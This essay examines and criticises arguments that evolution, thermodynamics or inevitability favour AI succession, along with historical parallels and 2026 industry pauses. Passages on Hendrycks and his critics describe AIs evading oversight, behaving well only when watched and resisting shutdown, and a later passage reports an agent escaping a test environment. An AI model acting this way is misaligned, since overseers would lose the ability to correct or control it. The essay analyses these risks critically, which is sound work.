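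He acknowledged that Spencer sometimes seemed to mean that evolved conduct is good because it produces more pleasure, which involves no confusion of words. But pleasure is then the standard, and evolution is at most a rough guide to what produces it. If someone objected that a particular product of evolution brings misery, Spencer would have to answer with evidence about misery.

Huxley had compared animal life to a gladiators' show in an 1888 essay. Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, disputed this description in a series of articles, collected as *Mutual Aid* in 1902. As a young man he had travelled through Siberia and northern Manchuria looking for bitter competition between animals of the same species, and mostly failed to find it. He saw animals struggling against snowstorms and floods, often by helping each other. He argued that the species whose members cooperate most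 are usually the most numerous and the most likely to keep developing.

Later biology supports much of this, but like the prisoner's dilemma, it also shows how much depends on conditions. Kropotkin, however, attacked only step 2. He still expected to learn ethics from nature, and thought the lesson was kinder. If he had found Siberian deer fighting to the death over grass, his case for mutual aid would have been weaker, whereas Huxley's and Moore's objections don't depend on how animals behave.

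### Machines as the next stage

Some AI researchers describe machine succession as evolution's next step. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would take over from biological life as heirs to human culture. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work on neural networks with memory underlies much of modern AI, has told interviewers for years that humans should see themselves as a stage in the universe's development toward greater complexity, not as the crown of creation. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, says the succession is inevitable.

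Huxley's point about lichens applies here too. Selection has produced brains in some lineages and, in others, parasites that lost most of their ancestors' organs. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that many early predictions about machine evolution depended on an outdated belief that selection drives life towards perfection. Schmidhuber could drop that belief and still claim that the most complex thing in existence tends to get more complex over time, which may well be true. He would still face Moore's question, and would need a separate reason to think complexity is good.

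Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accepts a version of step 2 for AI but draws the opposite conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must tend to inherit what made their parents succeed. Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three, because there are many AI systems, some suit their users better than others, and developers copy the successful ones.

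He then argues that competition will select for selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own influence at the expense of humans. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options and will usually earn more, so other companies will copy it. Firms that keep humans checking every decision will lose to firms that don't. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them, much as defectors displace cooperators. Machine generations could pass in minutes, so this could happen very fast.

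Hendrycks regards this as a disaster to prevent. He proposes designing AI systems' motivations carefully, constraining what the systems can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. Like Huxley, he treats selection as a force that people should work against.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that the process would be Darwinian enough to have these effects. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that the conditions are minimal and that populations can satisfy them to very different degrees. In the clearest cases of natural selection, variation is blind, changes are small, and offspring inherit only from their parents. AI engineers choose changes with some idea of their effects. They sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and they borrow freely from competitors, so lines of descent mix.

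Their main comparison is with domestication. Dog breeders also reject most candidates, but they select for docility and obedience. A dog's genes are still "selfish" in the technical sense that they spread by helping themselves get copied, but in a kennel they do this by making the dog friendly. A ruthless market could likewise select for AI systems that do what customers want. In their view, Hendrycks moves too quickly from selection in the minimal sense to the traits that blind selection tends to produce.

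Boudry and Friederich are right that competition alone doesn't imply selfishness. But this is reassuring only to the extent that the human breeders of AI can see what they are selecting. A breeder who can't tell a friendly dog from one that is friendly only when watched will end up with some of each, and an AI system that understands its tests is harder to judge than a dog. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision would resist being switched off and would endanger human societies, so the dispute is about whether humans will remain effective breeders.

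Neither side supports the view that we should welcome machine succession because evolution favours it. If Hendrycks is right, the systems that spread will be the ones best at spreading, which is not a reason to welcome them. If Boudry and Friederich are right, people are doing the selecting and can't excuse their choices by pointing to nature.

### Energy as a standard of progress

Some writers who find evolution too messy have turned to physics, where the laws have no exceptions. Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909, believed that energy was the basic stuff of the world and that all culture consisted of transforming it. Life depends on free energy, meaning energy that can still do work, and every real process degrades some of it. Ostwald argued that civilisation advances as people waste less energy in transforming it. From this he drew a rule for all conduct, the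 "energetic imperative": do not waste energy, use it. In 1911 he took over the Monist League, which Haeckel had founded to replace religion with a scientific world view.

The sociologist Max Weber criticized Ostwald's theory of culture in a 1909 review. He accused Ostwald of turning one science's picture of the world into a philosophy of life. Chemists have good reason to track energy, but that doesn't make energy what matters in law or art. Weber argued that the theory failed even for technology, where it should have worked best. He pointed out that a power loom can easily use more energy than weaving by hand. Manufacturers adopted it because it was cheaper, and cost depends on wages, prices and what people want to buy, none of which Ostwald could express in units of energy.

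The imperative did little to settle Ostwald's politics, because he could present opposing policies as efficient. Before 1914 he argued that war was a terrible waste of energy and campaigned for peace and an international language. After the war began, he told a Swedish newspaper that Germany had reached a higher stage of civilisation, the stage of organisation, and now wanted to organise Europe.

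In the United States, the Technocracy movement tried to turn the idea into a system of government. Its leader, Howard Scott, ran an "energy survey" of North American industry at Columbia University in 1932. He held that prices were a useless measure of wealth, since a machine does the same work whatever people pay for it. He also held that an economy based on prices would collapse as machines replaced workers. He wanted engineers to run the continent's industry as a single plant. They would measure the energy that went into every product and issue each adult an equal share of the total, in certificates that nobody could save or trade.

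With about a quarter of American workers unemployed, the idea caught on quickly. Newspapers took it up in the late summer of 1932, and by December it was a national craze. But critics then found errors in the survey's figures, and reporters found that Scott had invented much of his career as an engineer. On 13 January 1933 he gave a rambling speech broadcast on national radio, and before the end of the month Columbia had disowned the project and his committee had split up. A small organisation carried on for decades.

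Scott's downfall was mostly personal and doesn't refute energy accounting. The flaw in energy accounting is that knowing how many kilowatt-hours go into a hospital or a battleship doesn't help anyone decide which to build. Under Technocracy, engineers would have had to make that choice, and nothing in their training qualified them to make it for everyone else.

### The thermodynamic argument for acceleration

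The best-known recent version comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that urges faster AI development. Beff Jezos and bayeslord published its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in July 2022. "Beff Jezos" is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs a computer hardware company. "Bayeslord" remains anonymous.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with the work of another physicist, Jeremy England, on "dissipative adaptation". On the e/acc reading, England showed that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has arranged itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. The rest follows in stages:

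1. Living things capture free energy, and more copies capture more of it, so evolution is a special case of the principle.
2. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, since it helps an organism find resources within its own lifetime.
3. Companies, states and markets are "meta-organisms" that adapt in the same way, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence.
4. People should speed this process up and so follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

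The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos and bayeslord expect intelligence to move into non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. Verdon summarized the physical claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, December 2023). He said that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are exponentially more likely, so "the universe is biased towards certain futures".

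Spencer's argument followed the same plan as the e/acc text. It began with physics, moved through biology to society, and ended in support for free competition and distrust of government. The e/acc text draws on better physics, so the next question is how much of its argument that physics supports.

The text also draws support from biology. It cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, and concludes that societies should maintain as much variety and competition as they can. But Fisher's theorem describes only the part of the change that selection would cause if everything else, including the mix of competitors, stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, average fitness can fall even when there is plenty of variance. When the share of cooperators falls from 90% to 84% in the first generation,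 average fitness would rise from 2.89 to 3.00 if each type kept the fitness it had before. Instead it falls to 2.82, because everyone now meets more defectors.

### England's inequality

England's best-known result on living things is in England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*. It grows out of an old puzzle about time. The laws that govern individual atoms work equally well forwards and backwards, yet one bacterium regularly becomes two and nobody has ever seen two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and some broth. Physicists had already shown that these facts fit together through entropy. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely its exact reverse becomes. England extended this from single arrangements of atoms to whole conditions, such as "one healthy bacterium in the dish" and "two healthy bacteria in the dish", and applied it to anything that copies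 itself. The result is

βq + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

and the terms are as follows.

- q is the average heat that the replicator releases into its surroundings while making one copy.
- β is 1 divided by the temperature, in suitable units, so βq is the entropy added to the surroundings.
- Δs is the change in entropy inside the system when raw materials become a new copy. Building something orderly out of scattered parts tends to make it negative.
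- g is the rate at which each replicator produces copies.
- δ is the rate at which a new copy falls back into exactly the materials it was made from.

The left side is the total entropy produced per copy, and the right side is the least it can be. That minimum is 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, if copies form a million times faster than they revert, and 20.7 if they form a billion times faster.

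For a given Δs, the inequality sets a minimum on the heat that a replicator must release. It doesn't imply that releasing more heat produces more copies. England notes that, of two otherwise similar replicators, the one that releases more heat has the potential to grow faster, but that a replicator can also reduce the heat it needs to release for growth by being simpler or by wearing out sooner. In his example, a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour must release at least about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction actually releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer, which raises its minimum to 16, so it could not copy itself at that speed by the same reaction. In this case the less durable molecule has the advantage. The inequality doesn't favour complexity and has no term for intelligence.

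Even the biological reading of the inequality is in doubt. The general relation between entropy and irreversibility is sound. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived it by a different route and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. But Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that a replicator can't have both a fixed rate of copying per individual (g) and a fixed rate of reverting per individual (δ). When he extends England's formula to a population of n replicators, the minimum entropy per copy becomes ln(g/δ) + ln n. This minimum grows without limit as the population grows, so no replicator that produces a finite amount of entropy per copy could satisfy it at every population size. In a simple chemical replicator, the reverse of copying requires two copies to meet, so its rate depends on the square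 of their number and δ is not constant.

Real organisms die in other ways and turn into waste instead of back into food. Kolchinsky shows that if δ stands for ordinary death, the limit puts no real constraint on a bacterium. *E. coli* bacteria die at a rate of about 0.0005 per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6. England estimates that a dividing bacterium produces about 330 billion in the same units, more than 40 billion times the minimum. He had obtained a far higher minimum, about a sixth of the heat that the bacterium actually releases, by estimating how improbable it is that all the chemical bonds in its proteins would break within one division.

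The e/acc argument can stand without this inequality, because it depends more on a later paper by England and colleagues, "Statistical Physics of Adaptation". That paper compares two possible future states of a system and asks which is more likely. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique posted on the forum LessWrong, finds no error in the derivation but concludes that it shows much less than Verdon thinks. Dissipation is only one of four factors that affect how likely a state is. The others are how close the state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could go back from it, and how much the dissipation varies between the paths that lead there. States that dissipate more are more likely only when the other three factors are equal, and nobody can calculate those factors for anything as complicated as a planet.

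Verdon told Fridman that people produce far more heat than a rock of the same mass. The critique's examples suggest this is the wrong comparison. Sunlight that lands on a tree ends up as heat, and so does sunlight that lands on bare soil, so the tree hardly changes the total. Mercury takes in about as much sunlight as the Earth, turns it all into heat, and has no life. England's theory also requires an outside source of usable energy, as the Sun is for the Earth. The universe as a whole has no such source that anyone knows of, so the theory doesn't apply to it, and a "will of the universe" can't be inferred from the theory. If producing entropy were the goal, the best policy would be to throw everything into a black hole, which would create vastly more entropy than any amount of life could make from the same matter.

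### Verdon's reply

The obvious objection is that a tendency in nature creates no duty to help it along. Verdon answered this at length in 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. He argues that pleasure and pain evolved as rough signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, so people who want to maximise happiness are pursuing an unreliable signal. He thinks it would be better to maximise persistence itself, which any living system achieves by capturing free energy. He concludes that the amount of energy a civilisation captures is an objective measure of its progress that doesn't start from human preferences. He compares critics who call this inhuman to the people who shouted at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe.

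This argument is stronger than the appeal to the will of the universe because one of its premises is a value that most people share, which lets it cross the is–ought gap legitimately. People who care about music, their families or democracy want them to last. Verdon can argue that nothing lasts without energy, knowledge and technical skill, and that a society that gives these up will eventually face an asteroid it can't deflect.

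This doesn't establish his conclusion, though. Why a feeling evolved doesn't determine what it is worth. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped genes to spread, but a mother who learns this has no reason to prefer more descendants to a happy child. And people who want things to last want particular things to last. Verdon admits the difficulty when he says that a species that stays the same will lose out, while one that changes very fast loses its connection with what it was. He is comfortable with a future that includes machines with no ties to humans. But someone who hoped that her family or country would survive doesn't get what she wanted if something else survives instead and uses more energy. The comparison with Galileo doesn't help either, since Galileo corrected a belief about where the Earth is and didn't tell anyone what to care about.

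His slogan, "accelerate or die", is partly a forecast that groups that hold back will lose to groups that don't, so whoever wants a place in the future must keep up. This is often true of companies and has sometimes been true of countries. But a defector in the prisoner's dilemma reasons the same way, and the argument would be just as convincing in a race that left everyone worse off. Whether a faster society survives longer also depends on what it is accelerating towards, which no one can learn from thermodynamics.

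Verdon's best political argument does not depend on thermodynamics. He says that a central authority, however intelligent, sees only a small part of what is going on, that concentrated power attracts people who want to abuse it, and that a system with one controller fails completely when somebody corrupts the controller. He wants many competing AI systems, preferably with openly published code, and says he would rather die than live under a world government run through a single AI. Economists and political theorists have long made similar points about central planning. These are strong reasons not to hand society to one superior machine, so on that question e/acc's founder agrees with those who oppose doing so, even though he accepts that machines may eventually replace people.

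He also told Hsu that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress", which is hard to reconcile with his founding a movement to speed it up. The LessWrong critique points out that a person thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to follow the universe's supposed preference, that preference can't be very strong.

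## Declaring the outcome inevitable

Verdon uses step 3 of the argument when he says that nobody has the power to stop progress. This step is only a forecast, but people often use it as an excuse. They reason that if nobody can prevent an outcome, nobody is to blame for it and resisting it is wasted effort. People do have no duty to do what they can't, but this principle removes only the duty to prevent the outcome. It doesn't make the outcome good or permit anyone to help bring it about, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually doesn't excuse murder.

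### The "dying races"

Many nineteenth-century Europeans and Americans predicted that the peoples they had colonised would die out. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that within a few centuries the "civilised races" would almost certainly exterminate and replace the "savage races". These predictions had evidence behind them, because epidemics, violence and the loss of land were destroying whole populations. But the people making them mistook the decline for a law of nature, when settlers were causing much of it. According to a later account, the New Zealand politician Isaac Featherston said in 1856 that nothing could save the Māori, that the colonists' duty was to "smooth down their dying pillow", and that history would then have nothing to reproach them with. The Māori population instead grew from about 42,000 in 1896 to nearly 900,000 in 2023.

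Frederick Hoffman, a German-born statistician at the Prudential Insurance Company, made the same prediction about Black Americans. *Forging a Laboring Race*, a history of Black workers in this period, connects his work with the older belief that Native Americans were doomed. In an 1892 article, Hoffman wrote that the Black population would probably grow for only thirty more years and would then decline slowly "until final disappearance". His 1896 book *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, published by the American Economic Association, supported the forecast with hundreds of pages of statistics.

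Two of Hoffman's figures mattered most. The 1890 census showed that the Black population had grown by only 13.5% in ten years, after 22% in the decade before. In ten large cities, 32.6 of every 1,000 Black residents died each year, compared with 20.1 of every 1,000 white residents. He attributed the difference to heredity, or "race traits", not to living conditions. He concluded that education and philanthropy for Black Americans had rested on wrong principles.

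This conclusion was useful to insurers. In 1881 Prudential had cut the benefits on Black customers' policies by a third while charging them the same premiums. Between 1884 and 1895, Black legislators and campaigners got eight states to ban such discrimination. Hoffman gave the companies a scientific argument against these bans. *Race and Mortality* (1902), a medical journal's summary of his later work, quotes him as saying that equal rates for the two races would be "the height of folly".

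An insurer doesn't need a theory of race to charge more for a group that dies younger, but the theory affected what insurers did next. A careful insurer who blamed bad housing for the deaths would ask about housing and expect the risk to fall as it improved, while one who blamed race would see no reason to investigate further. The dissertation *Managing risk, managing race* traces the use of race in risk formulas from Prudential to the manual that federal officials later used for mortgage insurance. Mary Heen, a law professor, describes the settlements around 2002 that ended the history of race-based life insurance. Prudential compensated policyholders and gave $500,000 each to two Black charitable organisations.

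### Miller's rebuttal

Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, answered Hoffman in 1897 with *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. He accepted many of the figures but attacked the inferences Hoffman drew from them.

Miller first questioned the census figures. Black population growth had taken seventy years to slow from about 30% a decade to 22%, and had then supposedly fallen by as much again in just ten years of peace. Miller argued that when one observation departs so far from a steady trend, the first thing to suspect is the observation, and many people already thought the 1890 count was faulty. He quoted W. E. B. Du Bois, who had asked why these race traits should have had no effect for a century and then taken effect in the 1880s.

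Miller next showed that even the disputed count didn't support Hoffman. About 5.8 million immigrants had arrived during the decade, and nearly all were counted as white. Without them, the white population had grown by 13.35%, slightly less than the Black population's 13.51%, so if the Black growth rate was a sign of extinction, the white rate was too.

He compared Hoffman's mortality figures with those for other white populations. White residents of Mobile and New Orleans had died at rates of more than 54 per 1,000 in the 1850s, before sanitation improved. The rate for Black residents of Washington in 1880 was 32.6, slightly below the rate for Munich's whole population. Black death rates were also falling in most of the cities for which he had figures. The rate hardly changed in Charleston, but in Memphis it halved in about ten years, faster than heredity could have changed.

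Miller's best evidence came from the US Army, where Black and white soldiers were of similar age and health when they joined, ate the same food and did the same work. Tuberculosis had once been much more common among Black troops than white troops, but by the mid-1890s it was less common. Miller also pointed out that in 1892 Hoffman had named unsanitary housing, poverty and ignorance of the laws of health as the main causes of high Black mortality.

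One of his comparisons was weak. He noted that Southern states had lower death rates than Northern ones in the 1880 census, but most of the South had no system for registering deaths, so the census missed many of them. Later censuses, however, confirmed his forecast.

| Census | Black population (millions) | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 6.58 | 22% |
| 1890 | 7.47 | 14% |
| 1900 | 8.83 | 18% |
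| 1910 | 9.83 | 11% |
| 1920 | 10.46 | 6% |
| 1930 | 11.89 | 14% |

The rebound in 1900 suggests that the 1890 census had missed people. Growth then slowed for two decades, which might still have given Hoffman's supporters hope in 1920. The thirty years in his forecast ended in 1922, and the Black population grew by 1.4 million during the 1920s. By 2020 it was more than 40 million.

### Acting on the forecast

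The colony of Victoria, in Australia, based a law on a similar forecast. Officials expected the people they called "full-blooded" Aborigines to die out, after which the colony could close its reserves. The law, passed in 1886, ordered most people of mixed descent under the age of 34 to leave the reserves, on the theory that they would merge into the white population.

At Coranderrk, a reserve near Melbourne, Aboriginal farmers had built a successful business growing hops. The act forced out about sixty residents, shortly before the depression of the 1890s, and left only around fifteen able-bodied men to work the land. The government took almost half of the reserve in 1893 and closed it in 1924. The policy split families and took away the workers who had supported the old and the sick. It also made the forecast look more accurate than it was, because the law no longer treated many of the people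 it had expelled as Aboriginal. In the 2021 census, about 66,000 people in Victoria identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Migration from other states and a greater willingness to report Aboriginal ancestry explain part of that recovery.

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a forecast that causes what it predicts. It starts as a false belief about a situation and becomes true because people act on it. His main example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. He also described white trade unionists who excluded Black workers because they believed Black workers were strikebreakers. Since the unions kept them out of ordinary jobs, many Black workers could find work only by replacing strikers. Miller had described the same kind of exclusion in 1897, when 800 white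 workers in Charleston protested against a cotton mill that had hired Black workers in their place.

Hoffman's prophecy and Victoria's did not fulfil themselves. They made life worse for the people they described, who survived anyway.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls an outcome inevitable may be making any of three claims:

- **It will happen whatever we do.** An eclipse is like this, and nobody should spend money trying to prevent one.
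- **It will happen unless we coordinate.** A fishing boat that stays in port only leaves more fish for the others, but a quota that every boat has to obey can save the fishery.
- **It will happen because we expect it.** A run on a sound bank is like this. Merton noted that runs became rare in the United States once the government insured deposits, which removed the reason to panic.

A failure to coordinate and a self-fulfilling prophecy need different remedies, though they can look the same because in both cases everyone races and blames the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so reassurance is useless and only an enforceable agreement will help.

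Suppose instead that two companies get 4 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than two-thirds. When p is 80%, the expected payoff is 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, but when p is 60%, it is 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. A forecast that convinces each company its rival will never hold back could therefore cause both to race.

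Which game AI companies are playing depends on whether a company would still want to race if it knew its rivals had stopped. A company that expects superintelligence to bring its owner enormous power may well want to, but one that expects it to escape its owner's control should not.

### Inevitability in AI

Richard Sutton set out his case for AI succession in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

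1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession, either to AI or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. As of late 2026, the third step looks strong. The first step, however, describes a lack of coordination, so the argument shows at most what will happen if that continues. It would fail if governments agreed on a limit.

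The fourth step is doubtful as a general rule. The best mathematicians don't run countries, and power among humans depends heavily on money, armies and loyalty. AI systems might be different because they can copy themselves and work without rest, but that is a separate argument about what they could do and what people would let them do. "Over time" is also indefinite. A world of enhanced humans would be very different from a world without humans. Sutton does not claim that inevitability makes succession good. He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as something alien and horrifying.

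The fullest defence of technological inevitability is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Teams in Britain and Germany ran the first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton, who also studied scientific discovery and thought that independent multiple discoveries were the normal pattern. They add that societies with no contact,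 such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, each developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy.

This is good evidence that a single inventor's refusal changes little, since the world would still have had cheap aluminium if Hall had given up. But nobody had asked Hall and Héroult to stop, and both were trying to succeed, so their case can't show what would happen if all the competitors agreed to wait. Inventing a machine also doesn't settle what people will let it do. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* points out that household refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because of the electric power industry's influence, not technical necessity. That is a modest counterexample, since both kinds keep food cold, whereas AI that assists people differs much more from AI that replaces them.

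Barnett and colleagues anticipate two counterexamples. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, but they had coal and gas to use instead. Nobody has cloned a human yet, but this proves little because cloning would take decades to bring any advantage. They think the real test is a technology that brings a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. Their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

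The history of nuclear weapons also supports the case against inevitability. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Many countries could build a bomb today, but only nine have one, in large part because of treaties, inspections and alliances. States failed to prevent the weapon but did much to limit its spread. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago likewise rejects total determinism and argues that people can still influence which technologies they develop first.

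Barnett and colleagues also admit that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They therefore need a reason for their invitation to "accelerate the inevitable", and the one they give is that full automation would bring medical cures and great wealth. That may be a good reason, but it is a claim about value and has to be weighed against the risks of going faster.

The "silent consensus" that Dean Ball described at Harvard is vaguer. He said that people in the industry expect AI to become better than humans at running companies and governments, and therefore to take them over. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball replied that people who held this view five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence that they misjudged the speed of change, but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome.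 Ball acknowledged that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help to bring it about. An engineer who is sure that her colleagues have accepted the outcome has little reason to object, and they then take her silence to mean that she has accepted it too. Something similar happens between institutions. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, observes that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say that the race with China leaves them no choice. Each may believe what it says, but as a result nobody takes responsibility.

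### Restraint in 2026

The leading companies have begun to test whether they can slow down. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

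These pauses show that a single company can hold back despite competition, though doing so may achieve little because its rivals can carry on in the meantime.

Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to every new model, but the delay is still short because researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. These estimates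 depend on the forecasting model, which relies on a guess about how much AI will speed up AI research.

Restraint by one country could achieve more than restraint by one company. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. China's pace depends partly on America's, so the usual claim that China would carry on at full speed is too strong. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an international agreement. Amodei had already argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, although he also holds that the size of the risks depends on what developers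 and governments choose to do.

Many people inside the companies think the problem is coordination. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Their request implies that they think the outcome can still be changed.

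OpenAI's leaders went further on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They said shared rules were needed to keep careful companies from falling behind, and that OpenAI's own pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

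Their proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. Without those details, a company that fears being overtaken has little reason to trust its rivals' promises. The 2026 pauses are evidence about restraint by one company, but nobody has yet tried a joint limit with outside checks. If one failed, that would be much better evidence for inevitability than anything Sutton or Mechanize has offered.

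## Promising that the abler will rule better

The promise of better rule, the first half of step 4, is the strongest form of the argument because it appeals to the good of the people who would be ruled. They are more likely to accept a ruler who promises them a better life than one who claims a historical destiny to rule. The promise also depends on very little science, since a ruler could govern well even if evolution had no direction and nobody could put all minds on a single scale.

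### Aristotle and the Valladolid debate

In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle describes the natural slave as a person who can follow reasoning but can't deliberate for himself. A master plans for both, so Aristotle holds that slavery benefits the slave as well as the master. Other passages make this hard to believe. He admits that natural slaves often have the bodies of free men, and the reverse, so nobody can tell them apart by looking. In Book III he says that a master rules mainly for his own advantage, and looks after the slave only because he would have nobody to rule if the slave died. He also recommends promising all slaves their freedom as a reward, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they can't run their own lives.

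In 1550 Charles V, Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, suspended new conquests in the Americas and called a panel of theologians and lawyers to Valladolid to consider whether such wars were just. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had translated Aristotle's *Politics* into Latin but had never been to the Americas, defended the wars. He argued that the native peoples were as far below Spaniards in judgement as children are below adults, and that Spain could use force to bring them under wiser rulers if they refused to submit. He also cited their idolatry, the spread of Christianity and the need to rescue victims of human sacrifice. He thought the conquered gained more than the conquerors, and that iron alone made up for all the gold and silver Spain had taken from them.

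Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had spent decades in the Americas, took five days to read out his reply to Sepúlveda. He accepted that natural slaves might exist, but said they were rare accidents of birth and could not make up a whole people. He described the cities, laws and crafts of the peoples Sepúlveda called barbarians, and argued that Spanish wars had killed far more innocent people than human sacrifice had. The judges never issued a joint verdict.

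Las Casas spends most of this reply disputing Sepúlveda's facts, and those objections would fail against a ruler who really was wiser. But in later writings he argued that Spain could rule these peoples lawfully only with their free consent, a condition that applies even to wise rulers.

### Mill's despots and extra votes

John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, attached conditions to the promise. In *On Liberty* (1859) he called despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that the despot aimed to improve them and succeeded. He thought such peoples could not yet learn from free discussion, and that despotism should end once they could. The despot, however, would judge whether these conditions had been met. Mill knew that the arrangement invited abuse, and in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he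 warned that the public of a ruling country hears mostly from its own settlers, who have the most to gain from mistreating the natives.

At home, Mill wanted educated people to have more votes. In an 1859 pamphlet he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three for a foreman and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He later added that anyone, however poor, should be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination. He also added that the educated should never have enough votes to outvote everyone else combined, because he expected any class with that much power to use it for its own benefit.

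In 1861 Mill imagined a despot of "superhuman mental activity" who governed an entire nation well. He still objected that people who can't affect public decisions stop thinking about them, and that their abilities and concern for others shrink. The objection would apply even to a perfectly benevolent AI. A supporter of handing power to AI can answer that people might use their minds on science, art or local affairs instead, and that Mill had little evidence that voting improves anyone. Mill's objection also fits awkwardly with his recommendation for India, a form of government that he believed makes people passive.

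### Resolution 1514

Trusteeship gave Mill's conditions a place in international law. When the United Nations took over the League's system after 1945, its members promised progress towards self-government or independence, depending on each territory's circumstances. The governing power still largely decided when a people was ready, and it also ran the schools. In 1955 the Belgian academic Jef van Bilsen caused an outcry by proposing to free the Congo within thirty years. It became independent five years later, with fewer than thirty university graduates. Belgium had offered the Congolese almost no higher education, and could then have cited the lack of graduates as proof that they weren't ready.

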